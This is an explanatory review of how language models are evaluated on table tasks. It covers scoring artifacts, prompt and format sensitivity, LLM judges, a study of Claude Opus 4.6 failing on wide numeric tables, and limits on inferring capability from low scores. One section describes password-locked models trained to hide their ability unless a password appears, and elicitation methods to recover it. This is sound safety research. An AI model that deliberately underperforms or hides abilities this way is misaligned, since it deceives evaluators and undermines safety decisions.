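Gemma followed the requested format perfectly, but its answers were often too wordy for a scoring rule based on shared words. Qwen3-32B fell about 18 places in the multiple-choice ranking because of this rule. Every Llama, Gemma and Qwen model in the comparison lost at least 12 points on finding an answer in a passage, which is the closest of these tasks to a table lookup.

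### How much of this applies to tables

Hua and colleagues didn't test any table tasks, and the evidence from tables is mixed. The scoring method can't explain the reversal between row-major and column-major text, because at least 95% of those outputs contained a real cell from the table and the models were choosing the wrong one. But in *LTEM*, invalid responses probably account for about 2 of the 3.5 points by which LaTeX trailed HTML on synthetic tables.

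For tabular prediction, Grushina and colleagues compared two ways of getting a prediction from the same prompt. Either the model wrote a label, which a program then read, or the researchers compared the probabilities of the two permitted labels. These are the average ROC-AUC scores on 32 datasets:

| Model | Written label, no examples | Probabilities, no examples | Written label, 64 examples | Probabilities, 64 examples |
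|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.623 | 0.532 | 0.696 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.698 | 0.653 | 0.777 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.714 | 0.701 | 0.789 | 0.776 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.668 | 0.655 | 0.751 | 0.746 |

With no examples in the prompt, changing the scoring method shifted the smallest model's score by 0.09, but shifted the scores of Qwen3-14B and GLM by only about 0.01. Column names and a task description together had raised the smallest model's score by 0.03, about a third as much. Its score of 0.532 is close to guessing, especially since no score in this benchmark can fall below 0.5.

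The direction of the gap is a little surprising. Probabilities should help ROC-AUC because they can rank one row above another even when both would get the same written label. The small model's probabilities were apparently too unreliable for this advantage to matter.

According to the paper's abstract, comparing probabilities barely reduces accuracy except in the smallest models. With no examples, it reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 0.045, more than the 0.035 that the model gained from its first four examples. But the method was about 4.5 times as fast without examples and 1.4 times as fast with 64.

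This comparison doesn't test whether the scoring method changes the differences between prompts, because it used only one kind of prompt. A direct test would be to score all the prompt versions of a table benchmark such as ToRR with both methods and compare how much the scores vary under each.

### What remains after better marking

Later work suggests that the scoring method is only part of the explanation. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) attribute the sensitivity to prompts that don't specify the task or the allowed answers. For each dataset, they wrote ten such minimal prompts and ten with clear instructions, and tested models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20 to 30 points across the minimal prompts and by 2 to 3 points across the clear ones.

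They got this result by comparing label probabilities, the kind of scoring rule that Hua and colleagues blame for the instability. So the rule seems to cause instability mainly when the prompt doesn't specify the form of the answer. Clear instructions didn't always help, and on a dataset of news topics they lowered scores. Adding two solved examples per class helped most reliably.

In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) asked four families of models to choose exactly one labelled option. They converted equivalent labels, such as "1" and "A", to the same letter before comparing answers. For each question, they measured consistency as the share of prompt versions that gave the most common answer. On questions with a correct answer, consistency averaged 0.938 when they reworded the instructions, 0.873 when they changed the layout and 0.485 when they changed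 the order of the options.

The last figure may be the result of a marking error. Kamal and colleagues explain how they converted substituted labels back, but don't say whether they did the same for reordered options. If they compared only the letters, a model that always chose the same answer would look inconsistent because the answer's letter changed. For example, the correct option might be A in the original order, D when the order is reversed, and B after a rotation and after a swap. A model that was right every time would then have a consistency of 0.5.

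The best evidence on newer models comes from Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful type of typing or spacing error lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. The most harmful type of paraphrase lowered Opus's score by only 0.4 points, but GPT-5's by 5.7. GPT-5 was run with minimal reasoning, so it might do better with its usual settings. All the models had to answer with a letter, and some of the losses may come from failures to extract that letter. But a misspelt question is also harder to understand, so part of the drop probably comes from the models rather than the scoring.

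### Telling a marking failure from a model failure

An evaluator who sees a large gap between two prompts can start by reading some of the outputs marked wrong from each. Even a small sample is informative. If 60 randomly chosen outputs that were marked wrong are all actually wrong, then probably less than 5% of the outputs marked wrong are right (roughly 3 divided by 60). For a prompt that scored 48%, marking errors therefore probably lowered its score by at most 2.6 points, which is 5% of the 52% marked wrong.

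If some of the rejected answers are right, the next step is to rescore all the saved outputs with a better rule or a judge, without running the model again. In the invented example above, rescoring would raise both the 76% and the 48% to about 80%, which would show that the scoring method caused the gap. If the scores rose to 80% and 52% instead, the model would really have done worse with JSON.

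Evaluators need to count outputs without a recognisable answer separately and find out why the answer is missing. The scoring rule may have missed it, the output may have reached its length limit, or the model may never have given one, as when GPT-4-32k explained a program without writing it. Only the first is a marking failure. When the score comes from label probabilities, evaluators can do an equivalent check by adding up the probabilities of all the permitted labels. Pecher and colleagues found that accuracy tended to be higher when these probabilities were higher, with a correlation of up to 0.757.

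Judges make mistakes too, though on table answers they seem to make few. In *Same Content, Different Representations* (2025), GPT-4o agreed with a human on 96 of 100 answers. *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?* (2025) reports that its judge accepted 95.8% of the correct answers and rejected 98% of the incorrect ones. With those error rates:

```
judge's score = 0.958 × accuracy + 0.020 × (1 − accuracy)
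              = 0.020 + 0.938 × accuracy
```

If a judge like this is equally accurate for both prompts, it slightly shrinks real differences between them and can't create one where none exists. A real difference of 10 points would appear as 9.4 points.

A judge's accuracy can vary with the answers it scores. In *SciTaRC* (2026), a benchmark of questions about tables in scientific papers, the judge agreed with humans on 97.6% of GPT-4o's answers and 95.5% of Llama 3 8B's. If a judge accepted 98% of the correct answers from one prompt and 93% from another, a model with 70% accuracy on both would get scores 3.5 points apart. Hua and colleagues' results may include this effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 0.020 across templates when it judged its own answers, and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. The sample of outputs that humans check should therefore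 include some from every prompt.

The choice of judge model and the wording of its instructions can also affect scores. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B was almost always right about multiple-choice answers, but it disagreed with their reference verdicts on about 19% of answers in two of the four passage-reading datasets. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini chose between pairs of responses to ten questions, and rewording its instructions changed its usual preference on three of them. That is a small sample, and choosing the better of two responses is harder than checking one against a reference answer, but evaluators should still use the same judging prompt throughout.

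Once answers are scored correctly, a judge can also help sort the remaining errors. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to separate answers based on a misread cell from those where the model read the cells correctly but miscalculated. Three annotators checked 100 of its verdicts and judged 92.67% of them correct on average. If changing the table format increases misreadings, the new format has probably made the table harder to read.

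## Why Claude Opus 4.6 scores low on wide numeric tables

In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) investigated why a model can read every cell of a table correctly and still predict badly from it. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, small tables of numbers and asked it to classify new rows. It did worse than simple statistical methods, and its accuracy fell as they added columns.

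### One message and one answer

Claude got each task as a single message with three CSV files, which contained the training rows, their labels and the test rows. If the pump data had columns for hours and age, the files would look like this:

```
training rows     training labels     test rows
0,1               0                   0,1
120,3.5           0                   700,6.0
900,8.2           1
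450,5.1           0
```

The top line of each file contained the column names, which were only numbers. Claude's instructions were to analyse how the columns relate to the labels and to end with a list of predictions for all the test rows. It had no tools, and its response could take up to 60 seconds and 16,000 tokens.

Garnelo and Czarnecki began with 17 real datasets, most of them familiar from textbooks, and two artificial ones. In one real dataset, each row describes a sonar echo with 60 numbers, and the task is to tell whether the echo came from rock or metal. They split each dataset in 25 different ways, each time using four fifths for training and the rest for testing. A sonar prompt therefore contained about 166 training rows, or about 10,000 numbers.

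Eight classical methods used the same splits. Three of them find the 1, 5 or 10 most similar training rows and use their most common label. Logistic regression takes a weighted sum of the columns. A random forest, AdaBoost and gradient boosting combine many small decision trees, and a Gaussian process gives similar rows similar labels.

To compare results across datasets, the researchers used a normalised score:

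```
normalised score = (accuracy − majority-class baseline)
                   / (best classical accuracy − majority-class baseline)
```

The normalised score is Claude's improvement over the majority-class baseline, divided by the best classical method's improvement over the same baseline. If the baseline is 60% and the best method reaches 80%, an accuracy of 70% gives a score of 0.5. On the 11 datasets that Garnelo and Czarnecki kept for their main analysis, Claude averaged 64.3% accuracy and a normalised score of 0.42.

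### A probe for memorised datasets

They dropped four of the other eight datasets because Claude seemed to know them already. Their memorisation probe removes every row of one class from the training data and then asks for the labels of those rows. For iris, a dataset of flower measurements, the prompt would show two species and ask about the third. A method that learns only from the training data can't give a label it has never seen, so it scores zero, as all eight classical methods did. Claude recovered the missing labels almost perfectly for iris and a breast cancer dataset, and often for datasets of wines and banknotes.

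The probe may detect inference as well as memory. A model could predict a class missing from the training labels because the test rows look unlike all the training rows. The instructions made this easier, because they mentioned classes 0 and 1 even when the training labels contained only one of them. Standard methods separate the classes in all four of these datasets almost perfectly, so rows from a missing class probably look distinct. If Claude used this difference, the researchers removed some datasets on which it did well for a legitimate reason, though leaving out such famous datasets was sensible either way. A probe on newly generated data with equally distinct classes would help settle this.

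They dropped the last four because no classical method beat the majority-class baseline. (One of these contains finished games of tic-tac-toe. That is odd, since the board shows who won.)

### Four explanations that failed

Garnelo and Czarnecki then tested five possible reasons for the low scores, changing one thing at a time.

To test whether overlap between the classes was keeping Claude from finding a rule, the researchers moved all the rows of one class away from the other in five steps, until there was a clear gap between them. With the full gap, the classical methods succeeded, but Claude scored only about 0.4. It also improved less than any other method as the classes were moved apart.

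Long decimals don't seem to be the main cause of the low scores. A model reads a number such as 0.0371846 as several tokens, but rounding every value to one, four or eight decimal places made no difference. The length of the text doesn't seem to be the main cause either, since the average prompt in this test had 17,600 tokens, compared with about 33,000 in the tests that kept full precision on the same datasets.

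Classifying many rows at once might leave too little computation for each. The researchers sent the test rows in two or four smaller batches, each with the full training data. The normalised score was 0.422 with all the rows together, 0.412 with two batches and 0.407 with four.

Finally, the CSV format might make columns hard for Claude to follow, because it spreads each column's values over many lines. To test this, Garnelo and Czarnecki added the correct label to every row as an extra column, including the test rows. Claude only had to find that column and copy its value. It did so almost perfectly at most table widths, including 60 columns, so they rejected format as an explanation too.

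### Adding columns without adding information

Only the number of columns was left. Wide datasets differ from narrow ones in many other ways, so the researchers changed the width of each dataset by random projection. This replaces the columns with new ones, each of which is a sum of all the old columns with random weights. For a pump that has run for 7 hundred hours and is 6 years old, it might give:

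```
column 0 = 0.2 × 7 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.8
column 1 = 0.7 × 7 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.3
column 2 = 0.5 × 7 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.1
```

Anyone who knows the weights can work out the hours and the age from any two of these columns, so the third is redundant. The same procedure can turn two columns into 64 without adding any information.

Garnelo and Czarnecki did this with 20 artificial tasks in which the rows are points on a plane, arranged in shapes such as crescents, spirals and checkerboards. As the number of columns rose from 2 to 64, every classical method's score stayed level or improved, while Claude's fell rapidly.

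They also projected the 11 main datasets to different widths, from one column up to the original number. A wider projection preserves more of the original information, so scores should rise. The classical methods gained between 0.000 and 0.012 for each added column. Claude lost 0.009 per column, or about 0.27 between 2 and 32 columns, and was the only one of the nine methods that got worse. From about 16 columns on, it did no better than the majority-class baseline on most datasets.

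Claude probably does somewhat better on wide tables in their original form. Six of the 11 datasets have at least 22 columns. If Claude had scored zero on all six, it would have needed an average of 0.93 on the five narrower ones to reach its overall score, which was 0.422 before rounding:

```
0.422 × 11 / 5 = 0.93
```

That would almost match the best classical method on each, which seems unlikely. In an original table, one or two columns may separate the classes fairly well. Projection spreads their information over all the columns, so a model has to combine many numbers to recover it.

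The researchers looked for a classical method that makes the same predictions as Claude. In two dimensions, they gave Claude 60 labelled points and asked it to label a grid of 400 others. A Gaussian process agreed with Claude on 91.6% of the grid, and copying the label of the nearest point agreed on 91.0%, so Claude seemed to judge by distance. On the main datasets, however, the closest of 252 classical models agreed with Claude on only 64.8% of predictions. The researchers also tried replacing some of a classical model's predictions with the majority class, replacing a larger share as the number of columns grew, but this raised agreement by at most 0.64 percentage points.

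The amount of calculation may be part of the explanation. A method that compares every test row with every training row has far more to do in a wide table. For one split of the sonar data:

```
2 columns:     42 × 166 × 2    =  13,944 differences
60 columns:    42 × 166 × 60   = 418,320 differences
```

Claude couldn't write out that many differences in 16,000 tokens, so it would have had to do nearly all of the work internally. A batch with a quarter of the test rows still requires more than 100,000 differences, so the batch test doesn't rule out a shortage of computation.

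Garnelo and Czarnecki don't claim to have found the mechanism. They ran a second model, Qwen3-235B, on the two-dimensional tasks, and it also behaved like a distance-based method. But they tested only Claude on wide tables, so width may affect other models differently.

### What the copying test leaves open

The copying test shows that Claude can find and read a column in a wide table. The small models in Ma and colleagues' lookup task often lost track of the column at a similar width. The comparison slightly favors Claude, though, because a column of zeros and ones is easy to spot among the sonar data's decimals.

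Copying takes one value from each row, while prediction may require dozens from each row and a comparison with many other rows, so a format can be good enough for copying and still make prediction harder. To rule out format as the cause, the researchers would have had to write the same tables in several formats and compare the prediction scores. They used only CSV files in their main tests, so we don't know whether JSON records or a column-by-column layout would have given the same result.

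One feature of their format could plausibly cause trouble. The labels were in a separate file and neither file had row numbers, so to find the label of the 87th training row, Claude had to match it with the 87th label. The distance between the two depends on the number of columns. At about eight tokens per number, which is Garnelo and Czarnecki's own estimate, the 79 sonar rows that follow row 87 take up:

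```
2 columns:     79 × 2 × 8    =  1,264 tokens
60 columns:    79 × 60 × 8   = 37,920 tokens
```

A model that has trouble matching rows to distant labels would therefore do worse on wider tables, even if it could combine 60 columns well. The copying test couldn't detect this problem because the label was inside each row.

Results on the two-dimensional tasks suggest that this matters. In the grid test, each label was next to its point, and Claude drew much the same regions as a Gaussian process. In another test on the same 20 tasks, the labels were in a separate file and Claude also had to explain its rule. Its predictions failed to match the pattern in the data on 10 of the 20 tasks, although it had 160 labelled points instead of 60. The two tests differ in too many ways to attribute the failures to the separate file, but the second shows that Claude can fail even with only two columns.

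Other work suggests that presentation can affect predictions. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025) found that changing only the variable names could alter a language model's prediction error by as much as 82%.

None of this makes format the most likely cause of the whole decline. Putting each label at the end of its row would be an easy way to test the effect of format, and it might raise Claude's score on wide tables, but Claude would still have to combine dozens of numbers per row without writing out the arithmetic. Presenting numbers as text doesn't rule out good scores, because the model that Dong and colleagues trained on synthetic tables was competitive on purely numeric data. Their numeric datasets include twonorm, an artificial one with 20 columns.

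### What column names add

These low scores are consistent with the successes in TabLens, where some models predicted quite well without a single example, because those prompts included real column names and a description of the task, which raised most models' scores considerably. Garnelo and Czarnecki's prompts had neither. A model given "hours = 9000" can use what it has learned about machines wearing out, but the label "column 17" gives it nothing similar to use. After a random projection, even an accurate name would be useless, because nobody has written about a quantity like 0.2 times a pump's hours plus 0.9 times its age, so the model can use only the pattern in the rows.

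Fu, Su and colleagues (2026) measured something similar in *TabFM-Auto*, using AI agents that prepare data for TabFM, Google's specialised model for tables. The agents' changes reduced TabFM's error by 7.3% to 8.2% on 17 datasets whose column names or descriptions identified real quantities, compared with 2.3% to 3.0% on datasets with anonymous or generic columns. For example, in a dataset on aircraft wing noise, the agents recognised the columns for frequency, thickness and air speed, and combined them into the Strouhal number, a standard quantity in acoustics.

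*TabGemma* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a language model trained further on tables. The model outperformed carefully tuned conventional methods at classification when the data had meaningful text, but did worse on tables that were wide or mostly numeric.

Çelik and Purucker concede in *Why are LLMs missing on Tabular Benchmark Leaderboards?* that language models do well when there are at most 64 labelled rows. Both work for Prior Labs, which sells the competing tabular model TabPFN, so the concession goes against their employer's interest. They also wonder whether prediction from so few rows is a real task or a product of how researchers build benchmarks.

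Names seem to matter less when a program does the calculations. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) gave a language model up to 100 labelled rows at a time and asked it to write a rule as a short program. Their software tested each rule on all the training rows, then chose new rows for the next prompt, favouring those the existing rules got wrong. Replacing all the names with meaningless identifiers raised the average error only from 22.7% to 23.8%.

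Garnelo and Czarnecki didn't run their datasets with the original column names, so we can't tell how much they would have helped Claude. Column names would probably help more with medical measurements than with the sonar data, whose 60 columns are just frequency bands.

### The dispute over tools

Claude could have avoided most of the calculation by writing a program. Garnelo and Czarnecki ruled this out because a test with anything added to the model, in their words, "measures the harness". A harness is the software around a model that runs the code it writes, gives it tools and checks its output.

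There is a good argument for testing Claude in a single pass. If Claude instead fits a random forest to the sonar data, the forest finds the pattern, and its accuracy is a poor measure of what Claude can learn from rows in its prompt. Specialised models such as TabPFN also predict in a single pass, so the comparison is fair.

Kumar and colleagues' results partly support them. With 250 training rows, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an error of 26.8% in Google's general coding agent and 23.4% in the researchers' own harness. Putting six different models into that harness changed the error by at most 1.5 points. The harness can also supply the prediction method. In *TML-bench*, Pinchuk (2026) gave coding agents up to 20 minutes for a prediction task, and the instructions for the longest runs steered them towards XGBoost.

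The opposing view is that a model has the capability if it can write and run a good classifier. A human analyst given 10,000 numbers from sonar echoes would choose a method, write a program and check it on held-out rows rather than classify the echoes by eye. If a model does all of this itself, the predictions are its own work as far as the person who asked for them is concerned. Models also perform very differently in the same harness, so the harness can't explain the whole result. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Opus 5 had an error of 23.0% on Kumar and colleagues' tasks, compared with 28.1% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A conventional search for rules had an error of 24.3%.

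Fu and colleagues provide the broadest evidence. They gave a coding agent based on Gemini 3.8 Flash six hours for each of 51 datasets and let it train any ordinary model. The ratings below come from comparing methods in pairs, and a method rated 400 points above another will beat the other about ten times for each loss.

| Method | Rating |
|---|---|
| Random forest, default settings | 1000 |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1360 |
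| LightGBM (similar to XGBoost), tuned | 1420 |
| Coding agent | 1469 |
| AutoGluon 1.3 (software that combines many models) | 1490 |
| TabFM alone | 1785 |
| Coding agent with TabFM | 1980 |

By these ratings, the agent should beat a default random forest about 94% of the time. Most of the methods that beat Claude in Garnelo and Czarnecki's tests were about as basic as that forest. But the agent did far better when it could use TabFM, so a specialised model still adds a great deal. Fu and colleagues work mainly at Google, which developed TabFM, but they ran both agents with the same language model and time limit.

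Memorization is unlikely to explain such results. Pinchuk used four competitions from Kaggle, a site for data science contests, that opened after the training cutoffs of all ten models he tested. The agents had no internet access and couldn't see the test labels. In a contest to predict which bank customers would leave, the best model reached a median ROC-AUC of 0.928 in 20 minutes, and another reached 0.927 in four minutes. A smaller model reached only 0.813 in 20 minutes.

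The simplest version of Kumar and colleagues' harness falls between the two positions. The language model can't run code, but it reads the rows in its prompt and writes a rule, which a program then applies. With the same 100 rows per prompt, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite found better rules than a conventional search at every training size. With 1,200 training rows, for example, its error was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for the conventional search. So even an inexpensive model can find useful patterns in table rows when a program applies them.

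### When code helps and when it hurts

Code did worse than reasoning in words in an earlier comparison on tables. *Rethinking Tabular Data Understanding with Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on questions about Wikipedia tables. The model scored 59.5% when it read the table as text and reasoned in words, and 55.9% when it used Python. Swapping the rows and columns lowered the text score to 51.1% and the Python score to 12.4%. The model often wrote code for the swapped tables as if the headings were still along the top.

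The two methods also failed in different ways. Misreading the table caused 42% of the errors in a sample of 50 wrong text answers, and faulty code caused 38% in a sample of 50 wrong Python answers. Liu and colleagues therefore combined the methods by voting. On their sample of questions, a vote among ten answers from one method reached at most 67% accuracy, while a vote among five answers from each method reached 73%.

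Models have become much better at programming since then. *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2025 Task 8* (Evangelatos, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns questions into programs, which won both parts of a competition in table question answering. But code can still fail on messy tables. In *SciTaRC*, which uses tables in their original LaTeX from scientific papers, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 69.3% when it reasoned in words and 36.1% when it had to write a program.

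Code seems to help most when a table is regular and the hard part is calculation, and least when the hard part is working out what the table means. The sonar data is very regular and needs almost no interpretation, so a model tested on it without tools can't run code in the kind of case where code seems to help most.

### Who benefits from the result

Garnelo works for Fundamental Technologies, which sells a specialised tabular model called Nexus. The company launched with $255 million in funding (SiliconANGLE, 2026). She and Czarnecki also wrote the company's white paper, *Developing Foundation Models for Real-World Tabular Data*, which their study cites when recommending purpose-built models to practitioners.

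This casts little doubt on the projection experiment, which other researchers could easily repeat, but it is a better reason to be cautious about the practical advice. Garnelo and Czarnecki write that "no amount of prompt polishing" aimed at format should be expected to fix the problem, but they never compared two formats.

Çelik and Purucker cite the study as one reason people believe that language models are bad at tabular prediction. They acknowledge that nobody has exhaustive benchmark results to prove this, which they attribute to the cost of running the models, the choice of serialisation and the risk of contamination. They also complain that whenever a language model does badly, someone replies that the testers used it incorrectly. That reply has some merit when the prompt keeps the labels in a separate file, though it can also be a lazy excuse.

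Cost is a stronger argument for their side. Garnelo and Czarnecki spent about $72 on input for the 475 queries in their main test, or 15 cents each, and they would have to send the training data again with every new batch of rows. They estimate that a table with 100,000 rows and 20 columns would need 16 million tokens, far more than Claude can accept. Both problems apply only when the whole table is put in the prompt. Kumar and colleagues' harness can learn a set of rules for about 4 cents and then classify any number of rows without a language model.

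The obvious next experiment is to give Opus 4.6 the same 11 datasets and a Python interpreter. It could run all eight classical methods, compare them on part of the training data and use the best, so its normalised score would probably be close to 1. That would be useful for making predictions, but it would not explain why the model does so badly when it has to find the pattern itself.

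## What a low score shows about a model's capability

Suppose a model correctly answers only three of 100 lookup questions about wide tables in its prompt. We can conclude that it can't look things up in wide tables only if a model with this ability would have scored higher on the same test. That condition didn't hold in Ma and colleagues' experiment, where a model that scored 2.7% on the widest tables did far better when the same tables were written by columns.

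The weaker the premise, the less a low score shows. Suppose the evaluator starts with even odds that the model has the ability, and that a model without it always scores low. Let r be the chance that the test reveals the ability in a model that has it. After a low score:

```
chance that the model has the ability = (1 − r) / (2 − r)

r = 0.95:   0.05 / 1.05 =  5%
r = 0.50:   0.50 / 1.50 = 33%
r = 0.20:   0.80 / 1.80 = 44%
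```

In the last case, running a whole benchmark moves the evaluator's estimate only from 50% to 44%. For most table benchmarks, r is unknown.

What a low score shows also depends on what counts as having a capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing one. A model exhibits a capability if it answers the given prompts well, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would get good answers. A reasonable prompt must not supply the capability itself. For instance, when testing whether a model can translate French words, an evaluator may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not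 include a French dictionary.

By this standard, rewriting a table by columns is reasonable because both versions contain the same facts, but adding the answers as an extra column is not. Solved examples are harder to classify because they can show the model the answer format or the rule itself. The dispute over giving Claude a Python interpreter is partly about the same distinction.

### Why a success usually proves more

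A low score shows only that the model did poorly with the prompt that was tested. Greenblatt and colleagues note that it is difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, because a better prompt may exist that nobody has found.

A single answer, right or wrong, is weak evidence of a model's capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns that one failed item may come from unstable generation, ambiguous wording or faulty answer extraction. One correct answer may be a guess, which is why *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) requires a minimum success rate before counting a task as solvable. The chance of guessing correctly depends on the question. A guess at a true-or-false question is right half the time, while a random pick from one of Ma and colleagues' 256-cell tables is right once in 256 tries, and two picks in a row are both right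 once in 65,536.

Testing a model on many questions rules out luck as the reason it succeeds, but a model that fails them all may still have the capability. If it fails 500 questions with the same prompt, all 500 failures may have the same cause, such as an unhelpful layout or a marking rule that rejects answers that include units.

Even a long run of correct answers can mislead if the model has already seen them. Tabula-8B's 99.6% on the labour-force data may be one such case. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit of 255 studies by Balloccu and colleagues, who found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to ChatGPT's models within a year. An evaluator can check whether a model is relying on leaked answers by changing some values in the table. A model that reads the table should change its answers to match.

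### What published papers report

Readers can judge whether a test would have revealed an ability only if the researchers describe the test. In *Frontier Lag*, first posted in May 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor measured how often researchers do so. They searched OpenAlex, an index of research papers, and found 112,303 records on language models from January 2022 to April 2026. They used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, and kept 18,574 papers that had tested a named model on an applied task in a field such as medicine, law or programming. They also used it to read the full text of 4,766 of these papers, and checked its output by coding a sample by hand.

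These are the shares of full-text papers that stated each detail, counting only papers to which it applied:

| Detail | Papers stating it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

The last figure was 0.6% for papers from 2023 and 3.0% for papers from 2026, so reporting is improving slowly. Even the 71.9% is less reassuring for work on tables, because the study's list of settings has no entry for data format and covers solved examples only under a general entry for prompting strategy.

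Most papers also tested models that were behind the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median paper's strongest model was 10.45 points below the best one available. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 7.9 points below Claude Opus 4.5. But the 10.45-point figure relies on guessed dates, because Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that tests took place 180 days before publication when a paper didn't say. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

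About half of the abstracts (52.5%) drew conclusions about AI or language models in general instead of the models tested. Papers with negative conclusions had not tested models any further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, so the data don't suggest that old models explain the literature's negative findings. Gringras and Salahshoor caution that a result isn't wrong just because the model tested was old. They didn't rerun any experiments, so they can't tell how many low scores would rise with a better model or prompt.

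### One format for ten model configurations

In *FinSheet-Bench*, Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues (2026) describe their test much more fully than most. They made 24 synthetic spreadsheets modelled on eight real ones from private equity funds, and put about 500 questions to each of ten model configurations. They used one CSV-like serialisation, which they specify down to the treatment of empty cells, and one zero-shot prompt, which they print in full.

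Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 82.4%. The three best configurations together scored 93.6% on simple lookups but 33.3% on the hardest question, which was to find the median ratio of debt to earnings.

Ravnik and colleagues write that their results apply to spreadsheets in this text form, and that JSON, HTML or images might give different results. In the abstract, however, they attribute the difficulties to language models in general, because all ten configurations struggled with the same material. All ten also received the same text and instructions, so either of those could have caused the shared difficulty.

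Test conditions can change a model's score substantially. In one evaluation, turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.2's score from 57.7% to 80.4% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 66.7% to 80.2%. The prompt asked for "direct, concise answers", and without reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote an average of 106 tokens, which leaves little room for working out medians. Testing only without reasoning would have underestimated GPT-5.2 by more than 20 points.

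The layout of the spreadsheet mattered too. Average scores were 55.2% on one version of a file and 86.2% on another, each with about 59 companies in five funds. Ravnik and colleagues suggest that the first was hard because it lacked a column for the fund, but the second lacked one too. The second did have averages under each fund, which may have supplied some of the answers.

The name of a question type can also be a poor guide to what its score measures. Accuracy on sorting questions was 37.5% across all configurations, but the automatic marking rules ignored the order of lists. Many of the wrong answers probably left out companies, so the score is weak evidence of how well the models sort.

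### Testing elicitation on a known ability

To find out how often a procedure misses an ability, researchers need models known to have that ability. Greenblatt and colleagues created such models by training them to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. An evaluator without the password would see only the weaker model's performance.

The researchers then fine-tuned these models on small sets of good solutions, without using the password. On tasks that need long answers, such as programming and maths, a single solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, it took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. When the solutions came from a weaker model, much of the ability often stayed hidden however many there were.

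One solution can't teach a model to program, so if fine-tuning on a single example raises an ordinary model's score a lot, the model almost certainly had the ability already. After several hundred examples this is less clear, since the model may have learned something new. The result also doesn't show that the same examples would work in a prompt. The MMLU prompts already contained a correct example, and the researchers had trained the models to do badly despite it.

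Natural failures may be harder to undo than ones controlled by a simple password, because they can depend on the context in complicated ways. The researchers had also trained most of the models to do the task well when given the password, which probably kept the ability easy to recover. When they trained small models from scratch with the password in place, recovery took two to four times as much data. A model that loses count at the fiftieth column may have no hidden skill to recover, at least in that layout.

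### When a score supports a safety decision

Underestimating a model is most serious when a developer relies on a low score to decide that the model is safe to release. If a poor prompt caused the low score, someone with a better prompt may later get the dangerous behaviour that the test missed.

The organisations that test for such dangers therefore try to find a model's upper limit. The UK AI Security Institute describes elicitation as a way to avoid underestimating what models can do. Gringras and Salahshoor report a similar point from Apollo Research, which evaluates models for safety: models that fail a task without examples or tools often succeed with a better set-up. They also cite METR's finding that, on some agent tasks, the elicitation method makes more difference than the model version.

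According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the worst behaviour seen in an assessment is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, so most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the danger. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should make developers state and justify the assumption that their elicitation was adequate. They add that developers can't currently justify many such assumptions well.

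*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 50% for how well it justified its elicitation methods. The framework lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools, but doesn't explain why these would match the efforts of a real attacker.

### The prompt a user actually has

Someone who pastes a spreadsheet into a chatbot uses one prompt, and probably not the best one. If the model can read a wide table only when it is written by columns, this person gets wrong answers, even though a specialist could have got right ones with a better prompt. For such a user, dependence on format is a weakness of the model as well as a fault in the test.

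Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this kind of weakness with 136 sets of four closely related questions on tasks such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a simple rule. They ran each question six times on 18 models. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a set correctly four times each, or 16 out of 16. The five models averaged 85.8% on this measure.

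The fall is smaller than it would be if errors struck at random:

```
independent errors:   0.97^16 = 61%
measured:                       86%
```

The errors cluster on particular questions. In one set about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Across all models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right.

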